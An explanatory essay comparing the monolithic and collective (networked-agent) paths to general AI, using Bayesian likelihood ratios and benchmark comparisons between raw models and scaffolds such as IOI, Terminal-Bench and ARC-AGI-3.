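# How to tell whether general AI is arriving as one model or as a network of agents

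## What are the collective and monolithic paths to general AI?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people routinely do. Researchers who expect such a system disagree about what form it will first take. On the monolithic path, the first general AI is a single model working alone with ordinary tools such as web search. On the collective path, it is a network of agents, none of which is general alone. Google DeepMind has employed advocates of both views.

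### Models, agents and scaffolds

A model is a large neural network that a developer trains on text, images and other data until it can take a request and produce a useful response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. The best-known models are general-purpose, but a developer can also make a specialised model by training the weights for one domain, such as medicine. Telling a general-purpose model to act as a doctor changes only the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, and leaves the weights unchanged.

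An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. It searches for something, reads the results, runs some code and picks its next action. A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, checks and retries. A raw model is one whose scaffold is only a simple loop with standard tools and nothing tailored to a particular task. An agent framework is reusable software for building scaffolds and teams of agents. Orchestration means splitting a task, choosing which agent or model does each part, and combining the results. Either a program or another model can do it.

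There is no agreed threshold for "general" AI, and the choice affects which systems qualify. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) requires a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a system match the median human on most cognitive tasks. A single model with a few stubborn gaps could meet the second definition but not the first, while a network might fill those gaps with other agents. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in particular domains, so an "archipelago" of specialised experts would also count as general intelligence, and may already be accumulating.

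### The collective path

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They start from the unevenness of present systems, which can reason at doctoral level on hard problems but fail at easy ones. If agents have different weaknesses, a group can send each task to the member that does it best and split up tasks that no member could do alone. Some of the unevenness they described in 2025 has since shrunk. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

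In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A writes the report. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which by assumption none of them can do alone.

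The example shows how agents might divide the work more clearly than why they must. B has search, C has a parser and D has a code interpreter, but on the monolithic path one capable model with all three tools could write the same report. The hypothesis therefore depends on differences between agents that giving one model more tools would not remove. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such differences could come from training on specialised data, the limited amount of text one model can take in at once, and scaffolds that build in the know-how of one field at the expense of others. They also expect cost to favour cheaper specialists.

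Such a network could form without anyone designing it. Shared protocols already let agents find and use one another's skills and tools. General ability might build up slowly as skills accumulate, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. The network might not need a central orchestrator if agents can buy missing skills from each other. People could fill some narrow roles, and the network would still count as general AI in a weaker sense as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. General AI would then be, in the paper's phrase, a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

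A forerunner of this picture is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler proposed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translation. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. Each request goes to the nearest service. If no tile covers the request, a layer of services that is slower and uses more resources builds a new one, with automated AI research behind it. Since developing new services is itself a service, the collection can keep extending its own range, and Drexler argues that this already amounts to general intelligence. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a workshop talk from January 2019, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role that "general" has in AGI.

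Drexler, however, argued mainly against the idea of a unitary agent with goals of its own, which is different from a single set of weights. His translation service could draw on knowledge of philosophy, history and engineering and still only translate. A large language model that answers bounded requests in every field therefore doesn't fit neatly into either account. It somewhat resembles a provider of Drexler's services, but it is the monolith in Tomašev and colleagues' contrast. Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, when a single model with that breadth was not an obvious thing to plan for.

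Other advocates of the collective path make stronger claims. *Holos* (2026), which presents a web-scale system of agents, doubts that any monolithic model will generalise robustly across varied real environments. *Position* (2026) observes that no single model leads on every benchmark. It concedes that the field lacked a concrete proof that systems of agents are superior overall, and offers derivations to help supply one.

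### The monolithic path

The first reason to expect a single model is that performance has often improved predictably, along approximate power laws, as developers scaled up weights, data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical reasons, which they call inconclusive, to think that the current approach could go well past human level. They also report a fairly broad consensus that this approach is not enough even for general AI, because it lacks such things as near-unlimited context and the ability to keep learning after training. Proponents of the monolithic path expect further training and redesign to build these features into the model, while proponents of the collective path think scaffolds and other agents can supply them from outside.

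In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a reason to expect capabilities to move from the systems built around a model into the model itself. Before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems, called scaffolds, that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained models to reason, and they gave better results on the same questions without a scaffold. Brown expected today's scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" too, along with routers, the programs that choose which model should handle a request. He said OpenAI wanted "a single unified model". This process is generally called absorption, which means that after further training, a model does for itself what a scaffold used to do for it. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, makes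 much the same prediction in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. One past case of absorption does not establish that every useful scaffold will be absorbed, and Brown allowed that he could be wrong about routers.

Another reason to build a single model is that skills can transfer. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that improving a large model at coding can improve its general reasoning. Where that happens, training separate specialist models gives up part of the benefit. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, gave Latent Space a related argument about resources in February 2026. Several Google teams had been training separate language and multimodal models, and Dean wrote a one-page memo calling it stupid to spread computing power and the best people so thinly. He proposed one model that would be good at everything, and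 the Gemini models followed. Fortune (2026) later quoted him on the prospect of PhD-level expertise "in a model across many different domains".

Transfer has limits, though. Dean pointed out in the same interview that more training data for one ability can leave less room for another. He would like a strong base model that could call on modules for health, robotics or rare languages, which is a step away from the pure monolith.

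The most formal argument concerns what agents lose when they pass work to each other. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for everything a single agent has in front of it, and M for the messages that a team passes along. The team produces M from C, so M cannot contain anything about Y that C lacked:

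I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M. The proof is that an agent that holds C could always write the team's messages itself and then answer exactly as the team's last member would have.

The theorem depends heavily on two conditions. First, the single agent must make perfect use of its context, but real models get worse as the context grows. When that happens, the inequality no longer compares the team with what the single agent actually uses. Second, the team must not bring in new information. An agent with access to a private database adds information that was never in C, so the theorem doesn't apply.

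*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the errors caused by long contexts with those caused by handovers. In an illustration with invented but plausible numbers, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. With a fresh context, it fails about 1 per cent of steps. If it carries its whole history, the failure rate reaches 5 per cent by the twenty-second transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth. Each handover to a fresh agent reduces the chance of success by about 2 per cent, so splitting a long enough job makes success more likely. A single agent that summarises its earlier work to free up space faces the same reduction. Lost context is therefore a good argument against splitting short tasks, but its strength for long tasks depends on how well models come to use long contexts.

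### Four differences, and a case in the middle

"One model or many agents" bundles together four differences that can come apart.

The collective and monolithic paths can differ in how many sets of weights they use. A company could train separate models for law, chemistry and programming, or run one model for all of them. Two agents with identical weights can still differ in skill if only one has a laboratory database or a well-made scaffold. The number of operators is also independent of the number of models, since a single firm can run a dozen different models, and a thousand firms can rent the same model and let their agents trade. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that nobody planned, because a developer who builds a modular system on purpose can at least include safeguards.

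The remaining difference is where added ability comes from. A group of agents may outperform its members because they know different things, because it does more work at once, or because it catches more errors. Only the first of these closely matches the idea of a patchwork.

These distinctions matter because developers very often run many copies of one model as a team. They can copy a trained model perfectly and start or stop copies as needed. According to slides from a 2026 guest lecture at Stanford, an engineering reason to use a team of copies is that parallel work can avoid the waiting time that eventually becomes the bottleneck when a model reasons one step at a time.

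Tomašev and colleagues expressly allow their agents to be "copies or instances of a single base model", and count this as an advantage, since copies should be less likely to pull in different directions. But the allowance blurs their own contrast. Complementary skills were supposed to make the patchwork general, and copies begin with the same skills. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, a matter of different prompts for a generalist model, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. A team of copies that became general when no single copy was would meet the letter of the patchwork hypothesis. Most of the credit would still belong to whoever trained the one model. It makes sense to keep three cases apart:

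| | One model | Copies of one model | Network of different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set, one agent | One set, many agents | Usually several sets |
| Skills | One broad range | The same at root; prompts and tools vary | Complementary |
| Operators | One | Usually one | One or many |
| Added ability comes from | Better training, longer reasoning | Parallel work, mutual checking | Skills that other members lack |

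Collectives may also come after general AI instead of before it. Genewein and colleagues suppose that single general agents arrive first and that collectives may then take them to superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts working for ten years. More copies would not make any one agent cleverer, but they could staff very capable organisations. Franklin is an author of both Google DeepMind papers, which are compatible, since agents could work together both before general AI and after it. Brown similarly predicts the end of scaffolds but hopes, in the same interview, that billions of AIs will build something like a civilisation by cooperating and competing over a long time.

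Which path general AI takes matters for safety because most testing covers one system at a time. A developer could test every agent in a network, correctly find that none of them is general, and still miss an ability that exists only when they work together. If the agents belong to different companies, it may be nobody's job to test the group.

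## What makes an observation evidence for one path?

An observation supports one path only if it is more probable on that path than on the other. For example, a team of agents setting a record on a coding benchmark doesn't by itself support the collective path, because engineers on the monolithic path would also build teams around the best model available, and those teams would also set records.

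The likelihood ratio measures how much support an observation gives. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule then says how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks the monolithic path is three times as likely as the collective path. Her odds on the collective path are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent if there are no other possibilities. She then learns that a network of different models has beaten every single model on a broad set of tasks at equal cost. If she gave that result a 60 per cent chance on the collective path and 20 per cent on the monolithic path, the likelihood ratio is 3, and her odds become 3 to 3, or 50 per cent. If she had instead given it a 50 per cent chance on the monolithic path, the ratio would be only 1.2, and her probability would rise to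 about 29 per cent. A defeat for the network would also have been evidence. With the original numbers, its likelihood ratio would be 40/80, or one half, and her probability would fall to about 14 per cent.

The likelihood ratio captures the full effect of the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, so how impressive the result is makes no further difference. Ratios from independent observations multiply, but ten leaderboards with the same system at the top are much closer to one observation than to ten, so a forecaster who multiplies ten ratios will become far too confident. The odds also compare only the hypotheses on the list. The list has to include copies of one model working as a team, or their successes will be counted as evidence for one of the other two cases.

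### Signs of arrival and signs of the route

A single general model would be fairly easy to recognise, because evaluators could run standard tests on it. A network might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for one that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best coalitions of agents can do, and how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They would also map the traffic between agents to find stable, dense sub-networks, which they call "intelligence cores". A sudden jump in a group's problem-solving would be a particular warning sign if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

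Some of these signs distinguish the paths much better than others. Coalitions will manage harder tasks on either path, because they improve when their members do, so the useful measure is the gap between the best coalition and the best single agent. A dense sub-network could be one company's copies of one model working on a large codebase. It may also be hard to tell which agents belong to it, since agents can start sub-agents, copy themselves or disappear.

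A network solving tasks that none of its members can solve comes closest to the definition of the collective path, but the members may fail only because they lack information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing teams with single agents, gives an example in which three agents each hold one random binary digit and must say whether the sum is odd. One or two of the digits reveal nothing about the answer, while all three determine it. Any one of the agents could solve the task if it had the other two digits. A fair test would therefore give the single agent all the information and tools that the network had.

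These are mostly signs that general AI has arrived, or nearly arrived, by the collective path. They could be close to decisive, but they come late. Forecasters can see signs of the route earlier, such as which systems hold the records, whether teams win at equal cost, how far specialised models spread and where the money goes. These earlier signs have likelihood ratios closer to 1 because the route can change. For example, teams might lead for three years and then lose to a single model that becomes general first.

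A single model that passes every test of generality shows that general AI exists, but not that it first arrived as one model. If a network of weaker agents could have passed the same tests a year earlier, general AI first arrived as a network, and nobody would know unless someone had been testing groups of agents.

### A change that tests of single agents would miss

Signs of which path general AI is taking would give little warning if the final stage were sudden. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which it can be sudden. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses a point. If both defer, each gets 3 points. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that divide the roles between them average 4 points per meeting, while agents that choose independently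 average 2.5 in equilibrium. Each agent carries a record of its past choices, and partners compare records, imperfectly, to decide who should go. Playing a role strengthens the record, which makes the role easier to read at the next meeting.

Stable roles form when the strength of this feedback loop exceeds 1. The strength is the product of how long the records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly the channel transmits them and how strong the shared conventions are. An operator can therefore push it past 1 by improving the routing or reducing the noise, without changing any agent. Each agent would score the same on tests before and after, so Puelma Touzel, applying this to the patchwork hypothesis, concludes that evaluations of individual agents would not detect the transition. But in the model, agents below a certain level of ability never form stable roles, however good the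 orchestration.

This theory describes a game with two moves, and a stable division of labour is far from general intelligence. Still, the theory shows why some reassuring observations may have likelihood ratios near 1. If better coordination can produce a jump, flat scores for individual agents are about as probable just before the jump as when no jump is coming. A period without change is also weak evidence, because in some versions of the model one division of roles forms, nothing happens for a long time, and then many form at once.

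The absence of early signs doesn't support a hypothesis just because the hypothesis is compatible with it, so people who expect a sudden change need to name something that should be visible beforehand. Puelma Touzel suggests measuring the statistical spread of the agents' records, which reveals the coming pattern of roles before any role appears. This requires access to the platform's data, which the operator has no incentive to provide.

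### Four ways to misread a team's success

If a team of agents beats the best single model, that may be weaker evidence for the collective path than it seems, for four common reasons.

A team of agents may beat a single model only because it used more computing power. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, and a single model also does better when it answers several times and the majority answer is used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses a comparison by Choi and colleagues in which one run of a model averaged 67.0 per cent and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5. A majority vote over the five opening answers, before any debate, averaged 74.7, so the apparent gain from debate came from asking five times. A team has shown an advantage only if it beats a single agent that had at least as large a computing budget.

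If a team wins but its members are all copies of one model, the win raises the probability that copies will reach general AI first, but barely raises the probability that a network of agents with complementary skills will. Even when the members of a team differ, their differences may not be the reason it won. A tester can check by replacing every member with a copy of the strongest one, keeping the prompts, tools and budget the same. If the score drops, the other models were contributing something that the strongest one lacked. Otherwise, the team didn't need different models.

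Evidence goes out of date when models absorb the work of scaffolds. A scaffold that splits a task among agents may beat the raw model in March, but by September a new model may split the task itself. The March result would then hold only for the older model. Absorption can also hide the use of many agents. A developer could train a model to start copies of itself and merge their work, then sell the system as one model. The model's weights would handle the orchestration, but many agents would still do the work.

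Researchers can control for absorption by running both the old scaffold and the simple loop on each new model, with the same tasks and budget, and logging how many agents each run starts. If the performance gap narrows with each release, the scaffold was a temporary fix. A gap that lasted through several releases would be much harder to explain if AI is on the monolithic path.

People may also have supplied the missing skill. If a mathematician chooses the problem, picks the one promising draft of six and repairs the proof, the result depends on abilities that none of the agents showed. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, found that people had formulated or selected the main research question in every case it covered. It presents this as a fact about its sample, not a limit on what AI can do. Recording who formulated the question,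 solved it, checked the answer and wrote it up would show which skills people supplied.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers a coarser measure, a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 5, it can find important problems and pursue them without human intervention. Because the scale measures how much people intervene rather than how clever the system is, a tester can use it to control for human help. A forecaster would learn very little from comparing a team at level 2 with a single model at level 4, since the team would be getting more help. A tester could also equalize help by giving both systems the same expert for the same number of hours.

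### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

Even a clear result can make two people disagree more if neither said beforehand what they expected. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had this problem in 2017. They had argued about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom", on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected progress to come from an economy of firms that shared tools and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind, could put one project far ahead. Their question overlaps with the question of whether general AI will arrive as one model or many agents, but the two aren't the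 same.

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It passed human level after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program got better by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. It also merged the separate neural networks that earlier versions had used to propose moves and to judge positions. DeepMind hadn't needed a market of specialised components from other companies. Computer Go had also gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, without any AI improving itself.

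Hanson replied within days that AlphaGo Zero's result was hardly evidence at all. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms for sorting lists and linear regression for some kinds of prediction, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But software that does many different things has usually needed complex combinations of such tools, and in those systems the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. Hanson had claimed only that simple tools would not be enough, so finding another one did not contradict him. He thought better evidence would come from how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

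Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what the program had done but disagreed about how probable Hanson's view had made it. If his view implied that Go would require a large stock of human knowledge and parts from many suppliers, the result counted heavily against it. If his view allowed for quick progress in any narrow domain, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. That could be right, since a result can be improbable on both views and still much less improbable on one, but we can't check because neither man had stated probabilities beforehand.

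Predictions about broad systems would have settled more. People could have predicted whether the same training method, nearly unchanged, would soon master many fields outside games, whether the most general systems would learn from human knowledge or do without it, and whether those systems would have one main component or hundreds. Another fair test would have been the one Hanson asked for after an earlier AlphaGo success, which was to use a dataset of software projects to check whether advances in AI were larger and more general than advances in other software.

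Evidence from later systems was mixed. 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) points out that GPT-3 was mostly one giant network with broad abilities, which seems to favour Yudkowsky, but developers train such models on a large share of everything people have written, which seems to support Hanson. AlphaGo Zero had made it seem that a single network and independence from human knowledge went together, but language models have only the first. 1a3orn also looked in the debate for a clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple architectures would generalise widely, and found none. The review concludes that neither man's predictions on these points were clear enough for him to claim victory.

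A useful prediction about the two paths would specify the tasks, the budget, the date and the rule for what counts as one model. Advocates of each path would then give the probability that a network of different models will score best and the probability that copies of one model will. If the two sides give nearly the same probabilities, they will know before running the test that it can't settle their disagreement.

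## Are benchmark records held by raw models or by scaffolds?

If general AI is on the collective path, elaborate systems should keep the benchmark records, because each new model would do more inside a good system than alone. On the monolithic path, a scaffold may take a record, but a later raw model should soon pass it. But many scaffolds just give one model a better memory or a better way to edit files, and most aren't networks of different agents. A record set by a single-model scaffold shows that the simple loop wasn't getting the most out of the model, which is only weak evidence that agents with complementary skills will reach general AI first.

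### Two systems that later models overtook

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Engineers gave o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, extra training in programming and built a program to choose among its answers. The model wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, along with test inputs. The program grouped solutions that gave the same outputs on those inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 solutions per problem.

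The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty random picks would have averaged 156, so the hand-built selection added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model could already write solutions good enough for gold, but neither it nor the scaffold could reliably identify them.

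OpenAI later ran o3, a successor with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), on the same problems. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions and no clustering. During training, o3 had learned to check its answers, for example by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. On Codeforces, a contest site with chess-like ratings, the selection strategy had raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, from 1807 to 2214. Without that strategy, o3 reached 2724, which is 917 points above o1-ioi's unaided rating.

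o3 had absorbed the scaffold's work, but not all of it. It still wrote 1,024 solutions for each IOI problem, and a simple rule submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. Work on other models also returned to hand-built selection. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used clustering and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still paired its specialised models with a scaffold that refines solutions over several rounds.

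The International Mathematical Olympiad is a similar case. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and the search for some proofs took up to three days. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The comparison is inexact because the two contests had different problems and AlphaProof was a specialised model as well as a scaffold. Google DeepMind had also dropped only the formal checker, since Deep Think still explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

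### The same model under several scaffolds

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, lists several models twice. One entry uses Terminus 2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's makers, and the other uses a coding tool from the model's own developer. Two successive models from Anthropic show how to split a difference in scores (in per cent) between model and scaffold:

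| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 66.1 | 74.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.9 | 9.2 |
| Gap between scaffolds | 3.6 | 4.3 | |

Going from the older model in the plain scaffold to the newer model in Claude Code adds 12.8 points. Changing the model first adds 8.5 points, and then changing the scaffold adds 4.3. In the other order, the scaffold adds 3.6 and the model 9.2. On average, the model adds about 8.9 points and the scaffold about 3.9, so roughly 70 per cent of the improvement came from the model. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, another copy of the leaderboard, dates the two models only six weeks apart.

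Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between two scores has a margin of about 3.5 to 3.8 points. The gaps between models are clearly larger than that, but the gaps between scaffolds are borderline. Other scaffold gaps on the official board go in opposite directions. Compared with their scores in Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in OpenAI's Codex, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 8.1 points lower in Google's own tool.

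A model's score can depend more on who runs the test than on the scaffold. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 76.4 per cent in Terminus 2 but only 57.3 in Codex, while the official board gives it 83.4 in Codex. Faulty tasks can also create gaps that look like the effect of scaffolds. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent in Claude Code and 74.7 in a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA, according to Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026). Terminal-Bench (2026) then repaired 28 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution to finish. Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2, so Claude Code overtook Terminus 2.

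Scaffolds seem to matter more for weaker models. BestHub's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores* tested two models in five scaffolds each and found that scores varied by 12.5 points for GLM 5.1 and 27.4 for the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash. Scores for nine models in a single scaffold varied by 29.4 points, but the models ranged from a flagship to a lightweight one, so this overstates the gap between one release and the next. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that, on software problems, the Codex scaffold's advantage over Terminus 2 was 25 per cent for GPT-5 and 4 per cent for the later GPT-5.4. The advantage would shrink in this way if models were absorbing what scaffolds do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that all but the largest gap between the scaffolds it compared could be noise, although each scaffold tended to fail in its own way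 with both models tested.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial tools with METR's default scaffolds on METR's own tasks. One default scaffold is a simple loop, and the other adds an adviser agent that is consulted before every action. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than the defaults. METR had earlier found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, so successive models differed far more than scaffolds did. Some users doubt the result for Codex. A commenter in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a general consensus that GPT models work better in Codex.

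### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

The largest difference between scaffolds in a leading model's scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an agent must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results in two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard scaffold and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

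The better scaffold, which scored 36 points higher at maximum effort, gives a single model access to its earlier reasoning. It contains no team of agents and no advice about the games, so it is much closer to the monolithic path than to a patchwork. It also used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on games that Astra solved in both scaffolds. The gap between models is larger still. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. About six months later, Astra reached 62.7 in the standard scaffold.

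A scaffold can also score well because its engineers already know the task. The Decoder describes a hand-made scaffold with which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize keeps custom systems off its main leaderboard unless it has verified them, and by default gives models no extra tools such as code execution. Most custom systems go on a community leaderboard, whose scores ARC Prize doesn't normally check. These rules make sense for measuring models, but they mean that raw models will tend to top the main leaderboard on either path, so their lead there is almost no evidence for the monolithic path.

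The only comparison between scaffolds on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is old. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in both Epoch's usual scaffold and OpenAI's web app, though not all the same ones. On the revised version of the tier, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. OpenAI's comparison, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, gives 87.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 73.2 for its Opus 5. The revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement since GPT-5 Pro. But a score of 97.6 doesn't show how many attempts or agents produced each answer, so it is better evidence of rapid progress than of what a single raw model can do. It also leaves almost no room for a scaffold to do better.

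### A scaffold at the top in December 2026

On some coding benchmarks, scaffolds hold the record. GitHub's Copilot Fusion chooses and coordinates models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) placed it two points behind Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on an index of three coding benchmarks, at about half the cost per task. In November, GitHub (2026) reported that it scored 71.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and was cheaper than either. By 7 December it also led a new version of the index, with 60 points to 59 for Gemini 4 Neon and 58 for Fable 5.2, according to 凤凰网科技's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

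A one-point lead could easily be noise. The lead on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss because the winning team spent less, and higher spending is the usual suspected reason for a team's win. This record fits the collective path better than any other here, but it doesn't show whether the lead came from the mixture of models or some other part of the scaffold.

Single models lead most other leaderboards. Snorkel AI lists the top three entries on 19 benchmarks besides Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the first-place entry is a single model on 18 of them and Copilot Fusion on the other. This count probably overstates raw models' lead, because a leaderboard ranks only the systems that someone has entered. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 64.8 per cent and does not list Copilot Fusion, which scored 71 in Artificial Analysis' own test.

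### How long a scaffold's lead lasts

A simple measure of absorption is the lag between a scaffold's record and the first raw model to match it:

lag = date a raw model first reaches the score − date the scaffold set it

The lag between a scaffold setting a record and a raw model beating it should stay short if general AI is arriving as one model. If it is arriving as a network of agents, the lag should grow, or raw models should never beat some of the records. The data should include scaffold records that still stand, because counting only those that raw models have beaten would make scaffolds' leads look shorter than they are.

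How long raw models take to match a scaffold's score depends on what counts as "raw". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* shows a scaffold called ForgeCode reaching 81.8 per cent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Codex reaching 82.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 in April. The lag is one month if a developer's own coding tool, such as Codex, counts as raw. It is longer under a stricter definition, because GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 scored only 78.2 per cent in May, even on the repaired tasks. The table uses the stricter definition where possible.

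| Benchmark | Scaffold's score | Raw model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi, 213 points, September 2024 | o3, 395.64, by February 2025 | At most 5 months |
| Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points, July 2024 | Deep Think, 35, July 2025 | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Symbolica's scaffold, 36%, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7%, September 2026 | At most 6 months |
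| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Codex with GPT-5.5, 83.4%, May 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Terminus 2, 85.8%, June 2026 | Just under 2 months |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Copilot Fusion, 71.2%, November 2026 | None on the leaderboard | Still open |

These figures are rough. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so its lag was almost bound to be a multiple of 12 months. Symbolica, an AI company, reached 36 per cent on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, but forum user lairv points out in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that the result did not qualify for the official leaderboard, so Symbolica's score and Astra's may come from different games. A model earlier than Astra may also have passed 36 per cent. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 figure combines scores from two testers who disagreed sharply about GPT-5.5.

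Even if measured accurately, a lag of a few months would be only modest evidence for the monolithic path. Models are improving quickly on both paths, so a new model will often beat a scaffold built around an old one. Engineers can then put the new model into the scaffold and perhaps regain the record. A short lag is much stronger evidence when the scaffold also adds little to the newest model.

### Hidden teams inside raw models

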